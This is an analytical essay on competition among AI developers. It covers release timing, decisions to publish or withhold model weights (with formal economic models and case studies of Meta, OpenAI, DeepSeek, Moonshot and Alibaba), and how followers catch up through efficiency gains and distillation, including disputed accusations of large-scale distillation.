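Releases might have become more frequent even if developers had ignored one another, partly because they no longer need to train a model from scratch for every improvement. They can train an existing model further, let it reason for longer before answering, or enable it to handle longer documents. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, describes companies releasing variants every week or two, "like patches to regular software". These methods explain small updates better than large ones. OpenAI, for example, said it had improved every stage of GPT-5.2's training, including the expensive first stage.

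More compute speeds up the larger projects. At the launch of GPT-5.2, Simo said that OpenAI's compute had roughly tripled in each of the previous three years, about a 27-fold increase. In principle, that could shorten a 27-week training run to one week. Developers use much of the added compute for larger runs and for serving more users, but they can also run more projects at once. Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions of its models at a time, which allows it to release one soon after another.

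Simo also said that revenue had grown at the same rate as compute, and described the two as reinforcing each other. Money is therefore only partly a separate explanation, because competition influences how much companies spend. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged its two main AI laboratories and started the Gemini project. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in TechTarget's *ChatGPT advanced AI, but OpenAI faces hurdles in keeping lead* that Anthropic's rise later pushed Google to spend more and speed up Gemini. If that is right, competition had a larger effect on when Google finished new models than on when it released LaMDA's successor to the public. Nobody can measure that effect from launch dates, because it is unknown when Google would have started Gemini under less competitive pressure.

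### When an earlier release spreads a capability

An earlier release spreads a capability sooner only if another developer needs to see the released model before building its own. For example, if a follower needs four months to build a comparable model after seeing the leader's, a release 20 days earlier lets the follower finish 20 days earlier. If the follower already has its own model, the leader's release date doesn't affect when the follower gains the capability, although it may affect when the follower goes public.

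GLM-5 illustrates both cases. Z.ai had no time to learn from Opus 4.6 and would have had GLM-5 whatever Anthropic did that week. But once Z.ai published the weights, other people quickly downloaded and compressed them, then released a version that could run offline on a user's own machine. They could not have begun without the weights, so an earlier release would have let them finish earlier. Followers that rely on distilling a closed model are in a similar position, because they cannot collect its outputs until they have access to the service.

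How much rivals learn also depends on what a developer reveals. Kahn reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, its vice president for training research declined to say exactly which methods had improved it. Rivals could test the model, but they had to work out how OpenAI had achieved its results. A limited preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, gives rivals even less to study.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI considered whether the launch could intensify racing between developers. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, includes this danger under "acceleration risk". OpenAI reported that it asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, so the first prediction was not tested.

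## Does competition lead developers to publish model weights or to keep them?

A developer with a finished model has to decide when to release it and whether to sell access or publish the weights. Competitors can download published weights as easily as customers can. Even so, companies under competitive pressure have often published weights since 2023, and some have changed their policy more than once.

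### Reasons to publish

A company can profit from a free model if it sells something that people use with it. Nvidia sells chips and publishes its Nemotron models, some with their training data. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, publishes many of its Qwen models and charges customers who run them on its cloud. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds a precedent in the free software of the 1990s. Microsoft was openly hostile to free software at first but later supported Linux, a free operating system, on its cloud service.

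A free model can also hurt a rival, because it limits what the rival can charge for a similar one. The damage is worst for a company with little else to sell. Meta is well placed to hurt rivals this way, since its advertising brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. But a company with that much income can also undercut its rivals while keeping its weights private. In 2026 Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, below most comparable models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

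Free weights are a way into the market for a late entrant, as Korinek and Vipra argued of Meta's Llama. Mark Zuckerberg gave a more defensive reason in a 2024 essay, writing that Meta needed to be sure of having the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" (quoted in jfiles.pages.dev's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is ‘necessary for a positive AI future’*).

### Reasons to keep the weights

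A developer that keeps its weights is the only seller of its model. Once it publishes them, any company with enough chips can sell access too, without having paid for the training. In July 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, the Hindustan Times reported. Competitors can also build on published weights. Björkegren (2026) recounts in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that many variants of the first Llama came onto the market after Meta released it.

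The better the model, the more a developer gives up by publishing it. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, express this as a trade between two kinds of income. A developer that chooses openness ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), receives this share of the revenue from the adapted model:

share = εω + δ(1 − ω)

Here δ is the share the developer could get by contract from a company that adapts its model, and ε is the value of the reputation it earns by being open. A weak model earns little until someone improves it, so the developer may open it partly to make improvement cheaper. A strong model already earns plenty, so the developer generally keeps it closed. Qiu and colleagues point to Google, which publishes less capable models alongside its stronger closed ones. Their theoretical model includes no rival developer, so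 a company might divide its products this way even without competition.

### A formal model with a rival

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) adds a rival developer to the analysis. Its economic model has an incumbent developer, an entrant with a competing AI model, and a deployer, which is a company that adapts a developer's AI model into a product for users. Openness, η, covers everything the incumbent discloses that makes adaptation easier, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms.

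The game has two periods:

1. The incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use, w, and chooses its openness, from zero up to a maximum.
2. The deployer decides how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, and use rises in step with quality, so Q₁ also measures use. The deployer earns θ per unit of use, pays the fee, and bears an adaptation cost of cQ₁² / (1 + η). Its most profitable effort is Q₁ = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.
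3. In the second period the entrant offers an equally capable model at the low fee. The incumbent matches that fee, and both developers choose maximum openness, since the game ends there and they have no later rival to fear.
4. The deployer stays or switches, then adapts the model it has chosen.

The deployer's experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of continuing with it by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. The incumbent's earlier disclosures divide the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + η, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ is at least η.

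The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering. In "Harvest", it opens fully, charges the high fee, and accepts that the deployer will leave. In "Defend", it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which encourages heavy use. The deployer gains so much experience that it stays even when the incumbent is fairly open.

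Xu and colleagues use θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5 in their illustrations. With these values and k = 0.2, the deployer's effort under Harvest is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2 = 3.125, so the incumbent earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81. The deployer then leaves, because 0.2 × 3.125 is 0.63, well below 1.5. Under Defend, the incumbent cuts openness to 0.33. Effort falls to 1.67 and first-period income to 4.17, but the deployer stays, and its second-period use of 7.5 brings in another 3.75. The total is 7.92, slightly more than under Harvest.

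| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Incumbent's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.00 |

With these values, Defend becomes the best strategy when k passes about 0.19, and Dominate becomes the best when k passes about 0.24. A small change in how much customers learn from using a model can therefore make a developer much less open, and a further small change can reverse most of that loss of openness.

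Without an entrant, the incumbent would always choose full openness, because openness increases use and use brings in fees. The threat of a rival can only make it less open. This seems to contradict the account of Llama as a late entrant's weapon, but Meta was in the entrant's position, and the entrant in this model opens fully. (It does so partly because the game ends after two periods. A real entrant would have to think about the next one.)

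The model also leaves out competition from outside hosts, which may be the largest cost of publishing weights. In the model, the incumbent always collects its fee, however open it is, but in practice outside hosts can take its customers, as they did with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The model therefore fits the release of documentation and tools better than the release of weights. Including outside hosts would make full openness less profitable.

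Forcing the incumbent to be open can backfire. At k = 0.26, the incumbent would choose Dominate. If a law required full openness, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the deployer's first-period effort would fall from 5.4 to 3.1. The entrant's model would become cheaper to adapt, but not by enough to make up for the loss. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". At k = 0.25, the same law would do more good than harm. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience helps it use the entrant's model.

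### Meta's two reversals

Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Meta's position began to shift in 2025. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). Meta probably also had a financial motive. Llama had disappointed the industry, and Meta had built a new research group that gave priority to models it could keep and charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. At first it offered paid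 access only to selected partners, which made the model more closed than the commercial products of Meta's rivals (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta began publishing model weights again on 10 August with Muse Glimmer. This 30-billion-parameter model was distilled from Muse Spark and has a licence that allows almost any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

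Zuckerberg gave the reasons in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay published the same day. He argued that a few companies should not control advanced AI, and that the US and its allies should lead in open models. He opposed restricting access to foreign models and wanted American ones to beat them. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

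Chinese competition is a plausible cause of Meta's return to open releases, but strong Chinese open-weight models already existed in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. By August, Chinese models were closer to the frontier, after Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Meta's new research group was also running by then, and Zuckerberg gave this as the reason Meta could resume open releases.

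Meta published the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta stressed its lead over other American open models, but the Chinese competition was stronger. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that, in Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one programming test and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85, although Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

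Competition may have persuaded Meta to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but by then the model was no longer Meta's best. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced the stronger Muse Wonder models and kept their weights. Zuckerberg had written in August that in AI "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta got roughly that advantage from Muse Spark 1.2, which it sold for about ten weeks before publishing the weights.

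### OpenAI after R1

OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in 2015, and it published the weights of its first language model. It released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of misuse, and kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors private. Björkegren recounts that some observers noticed the secrecy began just as the models became worth selling.

DeepSeek's R1 revived the question of publishing weights inside OpenAI. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would publish weights. Altman answered that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not their highest priority. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models that could run on fairly modest hardware.

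Taboga counts gpt-oss among the American responses to Chinese open-weight models, alongside Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. Altman's answer makes this credible for gpt-oss, although other reasons could have emerged in the six months before its release. The claim is less convincing for Gemma, which Google first released almost a year before R1.

OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it kept. With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave customers who wanted to hold their own weights an American alternative to R1, while putting little of its own revenue at risk. R1's success therefore probably increased the number of capable models held independently of their developers, but OpenAI's best model was not among them.

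### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, so it did not at first depend on selling access to its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and earned respect, which helped it attract talented people. DeepSeek was little known and competed for staff with much richer companies, so attracting talent was also a competitive reason to publish.

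Moonshot has less freedom to give its models away. It had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026 and was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing that would value it at around $30 billion. It nevertheless announced that it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. K3's size gives Moonshot's revenue some protection. Its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so most customers will still pay somebody to run it. Once other hosts have the weights, though, customers can pay them instead of Moonshot.

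Alibaba publishes some models and keeps others. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 derivatives of its Qwen models on Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues use Alibaba as a real-life example of a developer that discloses its models and sells the service of running them. But in November the company launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights, and said the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

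Alibaba had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, so this was less of a reversal than it might seem. The smaller models bring programmers to Qwen and Alibaba's cloud, while customers who want the strongest model have to pay for it. One would expect this division from Qiu and colleagues' model. Moonshot's choice is harder to explain that way, since K3 was strong enough to sell, but a start-up without Alibaba's cloud business or reputation may gain more from the attention.

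### Secrecy about methods

Publishing weights and publishing methods are separate decisions, and the leading developers have become more secretive about methods. Unlike OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and design, the hardware, and the training compute, data and method. OpenAI cited both the "competitive landscape" and safety, but did not say how much each mattered.

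Google DeepMind later slowed its publications as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive edge.

Developers also began to hide the reasoning their models write while working through a problem. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this reasoning and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. The full text would help anyone trying to distil the model. Taboga notes that hiding it raises the cost of distillation but not of ordinary use.

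Competition led OpenAI to disclose more of its models' reasoning, but also limited how much it disclosed. R1 displayed its reasoning in full, and users liked that. In the same Reddit session, Altman promised a more detailed view of the reasoning of OpenAI's models and credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, added that showing all of it would help competitors distil the models. In February 2025 OpenAI gave users a fuller version of the reasoning, but not the original text.

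Even developers that publish weights may be waiting longer to do so. DeepSeek published R1's weights on the day it released the model. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after releasing the model. One case from each of three companies doesn't establish a trend, but waiting has a commercial advantage because the developer is the only seller in the meantime. Waiting also leaves customers dependent on the developer's computing capacity. Within days of K3's launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers, who could not yet turn to another host.

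Cottier forecast in 2022 that AI developers would become more secretive. OpenAI and Google did, and OpenAI cited competition as a reason in its own documents. DeepSeek, by contrast, described its methods in technical reports, and in September 2025 it published an account of R1 in a peer-reviewed journal, including the cost of the last stage of training. Knowledge of how to train models near the frontier therefore still spreads, but more of it now comes from developers behind the leaders.

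### What investors made of R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares share prices around two Chinese releases, R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The main American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses.

| Change in price | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
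| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

R1 alarmed investors because it seemed cheap to make. DeepSeek said the compute cost about $5.6 million for the underlying model and about $0.3 million for the final stage. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and some analysts doubted them. But if they were roughly right, the industry might need fewer chips than investors had assumed, so Nvidia's shares fell furthest.

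K3 offered no such saving. In Taboga's interpretation, investors learned from it that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price. The shares that fell most were those of MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that publish weights and have little else to sell. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely fell or even rose.

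If this is right, a new open-weight model can harm other open-weight developers more than it harms the closed leaders. Contracts for betting on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic before their shares were listed fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively, although few people trade them. Publishing weights may therefore be a sound policy for a conglomerate but a risky one for a start-up.

The evidence is thin, however. Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of either release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares while the war between the US and Iran escalated again. Moonshot had also not yet published K3's weights, so investors were reacting to a strong new model and a promise to publish its weights.

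Björkegren examined yields on long-term US government bonds around 23 open-weight and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The model's quality, its distance from the frontier and whether its developer was Chinese made no meaningful difference.

The reason is unclear. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more firms to borrow to run models themselves. The pattern could also be a coincidence. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, and with 47 releases in under three years, the average trading day falls inside about two windows. Björkegren adjusts for the overlap, but still has to assume that release dates are unrelated to other events that move bond yields.

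### Prices

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, R1's closest rival. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running one large set of tests therefore cost only 29% less with K3 ($2,437) than with Sol ($3,443). The same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open-weight model.

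R1's low price did not bring down the price of the best models. Eighteen months later, Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, not much less than OpenAI had charged for o1-preview. Prices did fall for models good enough for routine work. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of Luna. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models selling for 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability. One of the studies found that open models' share of one marketplace varied with their relative price and capabilities, which suggests that customers treat open and closed models as substitutes.

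But for a long time many customers chose closed models despite the higher price. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can easily switch between models. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models, about eight times the $0.23 they would have paid for open models that performed about 90% as well. Taboga attributes this to other benefits of closed models, such as reliable service, ready-made tools and a supplier that a customer can hold to a contract.

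### Usage

OpenRouter's traffic has since moved strongly towards other models. Taboga compares three weeks:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share of those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies' closed models carried almost forty times as much traffic in July 2026 as they had when R1 came out. Free models evidently did not shrink these companies' business. Demand for chips grew too, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

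The timing of the shift doesn't match the release of R1 or K3. The four companies' share hardly moved in the year after R1, then collapsed in the following six months. K3 can't have caused the collapse, because it came out only four days before the last week in the table. In May 2026, OpenRouter's customers used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally. In June, their use of the American models grew by two-thirds and their use of the Chinese ones tripled, the Hindustan Times reported. A growing supply of good, cheap models seems to have mattered more than any one launch. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, so the whole market has probably moved less.

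Besides their price, open-weight models attracted companies because they could get them from several hosts or run them on their own servers. In 2026 Fable was unavailable worldwide for three weeks after the US government tried to restrict it to American citizens. According to the Hindustan Times, many companies responded by trying open-weight models. The Chinese government was reportedly considering limiting downloads from abroad too.

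## How do later and smaller developers catch up?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI. Both companies still release models that compete for the leaders' customers, partly by training more efficiently and partly by using what the leaders paid to produce. But the leaders can use most of the same methods, and savings available to everyone don't narrow the gap in compute.

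### Cheaper training

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year. Chips improve: between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Developers also find methods that need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one expression:

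performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. As chips and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a model to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

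To see how the two effects interact, suppose a capability costs 100 to train today and this cost falls by a factor of three each year. The leader spends 100 and the follower 10. The last three columns show what each developer's training run would cost at today's efficiency.

| Years from now | Cost of today's capability | Follower spending 10 | Leader spending 100 | Leader tripling its spending each year |
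|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 30 | 300 | 900 |
| 2 | 11 | 90 | 900 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 270 | 2,700 | 72,900 |

The follower gets today's capability after about 2.1 years. By then, a leader with a flat budget is training models that would cost ten times that budget today, so it is still ten times ahead and the follower is still 2.1 years behind. If the leader triples its spending every year and the follower doesn't, the follower will reach the leader's level of a year from now 3.1 years after the leader does, and the delay will grow by another year every year. Tripling is realistic. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year.

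The wait also depends on how fast costs fall. If both budgets stay flat, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits log(10) / log(g) years, where g is the factor by which costs fall each year. Better chips alone (g of about 1.4) would mean a wait of more than six years. The wait would be one year if g were 10, and about seven months if g were 60.

Estimates of g for training methods cover most of that range. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes estimates from 3 to 60. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This is the right quantity to use for followers, but it is weak evidence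 of how fast the frontier moves.

All of these numbers are uncertain, because outsiders have to guess how much compute most models used and many of the trend lines are based on only a few models. Some of the measured efficiency gain may also come from distillation, so adding the gains from distillation to these estimates risks counting them twice. Those gains can be large, as with DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute.

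Efficiency gains also do not always help all developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design for a small training run and 26 times less for a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, the developer with the most compute gains the most from the same published idea. This is far from certain, because the paper extrapolates to a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments.

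Followers catch up completely where better performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains nothing from a bigger budget. Pilz and colleagues expect the same in uses such as content filters, where even a weak language model catches most harmful phrases.

### Papers, code and people

A follower that knows what worked can skip much of the trial and error. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describes the history of language models as a repeating cycle in which one leader jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. After OpenAI released o1, several developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative guess is that o1 took ten times that. In biology, a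 small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Developers who are catching up now share much of the published knowledge with one another. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and described using it on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden jumps in error that can spoil a long run. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the US research institute Ai2, writes that many Chinese laboratories build directly on one another's innovations. He considers this deliberate sharing a real advantage over Silicon Valley, where friends pass on secrets in conversations after work.

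However, the leaders read the same papers, and followers still need compute to apply them. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't spare them most of the research.

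Pilz and colleagues argue that since the leading developers became secretive, efficiency gains have spread mainly through employees who change companies. This favours the leaders, which pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers want to work at companies with a lot of compute, so a new company has to pay a premium to hire them.

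Some people still leave the US to work in China. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, turned down a job offer from a senior Apple executive, and later founded Moonshot in China, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian version of a CNN report. He wanted his own company and thought China offered good conditions for one.

### Second-hand training tasks

Recent models learn to program and use software largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, a checker scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The workspace, tasks and checker together make up what developers call an environment. Developers buy many environments from specialist suppliers.

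Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, explains that leading developers pay "astronomical sums" for new training environments, which followers buy later at a steep discount. He gives no prices, but this means that competition among the leaders makes it cheaper to follow them, because the more they bid for an edge in programming, the more environments suppliers build and can resell.

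A developer that waits for costs to fall gets only the skills that the leaders wanted some time ago. The leaders are now moving into accounting, law and health care, where creating good training tasks requires experts and private data. Programming was easier because so much code is public. Lambert expects open models to struggle to keep up in the new fields, though he concedes that nobody yet has good measurements there.

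### Other developers' open weights

A developer can also skip the most expensive stage of training by starting from another developer's published weights. It then pays only for fine-tuning, which Korinek and Vipra describe as far cheaper than building the original model. Researchers in China and the US once built on Llama, and Lambert says Qwen has since taken its place.

This gives the follower a working product but not the ability to train the next base model. To get that model, the follower needs the original developer to keep publishing, and Meta and Alibaba have both withheld their strongest models.

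Open weights can also help a company that trains its own base model. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US start-up Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way.

### What distillation can and cannot do

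Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 was a form of distillation. In the original technique, a student model is trained to match the probability that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so a follower usually has to train on finished answers instead. Leaders also distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Distillation can save a lot of compute on a narrow skill. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, against R1's 79.8%. The version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, so a model can be too small to learn what the larger one can do. Based on a few such cases, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage by "several times" across a broad range of skills, but doesn't eliminate it.

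Distillation, in which a student model trains on another model's answers, works least well for reinforcement learning, the most important part of current training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them accounts for most of the compute. Another model's answers can give the student a good start but can't replace this practice. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers have repeatedly made a student worse by training it on a good teacher's answers.

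### Anthropic's allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

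Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that others in the industry had seen some of the same activity on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that China's government has rejected similar American accusations and credits the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) notes that Anthropic turned a commercial complaint into a national security issue, and interprets the American aim as keeping AI access and competition aligned with US interests.

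The exchanges may have helped some companies much more than others. On the day of the announcement, Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that those attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would come to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of its training, so Moonshot and MiniMax could have benefited substantially. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely be enough for an experiment, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

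Anthropic argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Beren Millidge strongly disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Millidge accepts that a leader's outputs give a new reasoning model a very good start, but doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without them. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected, predicts that losing access to these outputs would cause a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers, since companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

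Neither Anthropic nor Lambert is a neutral judge. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and used the allegations to argue for restricting chip exports. Lambert builds open models and trains them on text from other models. Training the same model with and without Claude's answers would settle how much distillation helped, but only the accused companies can do that. Based on the public evidence, distillation probably saved Moonshot and MiniMax time on particular skills, such as using tools and writing code, but it is a poor explanation for Chinese progress as a whole.

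### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the model's 2.8 trillion weights by 27 July. It met that date and also published a technical report and three of its training tools, Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. On the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to report, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 (2026). The selection favoured K3 because it included hardly any serious mathematics.

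On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, wrote that the US had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with advanced Nvidia chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions the day before.

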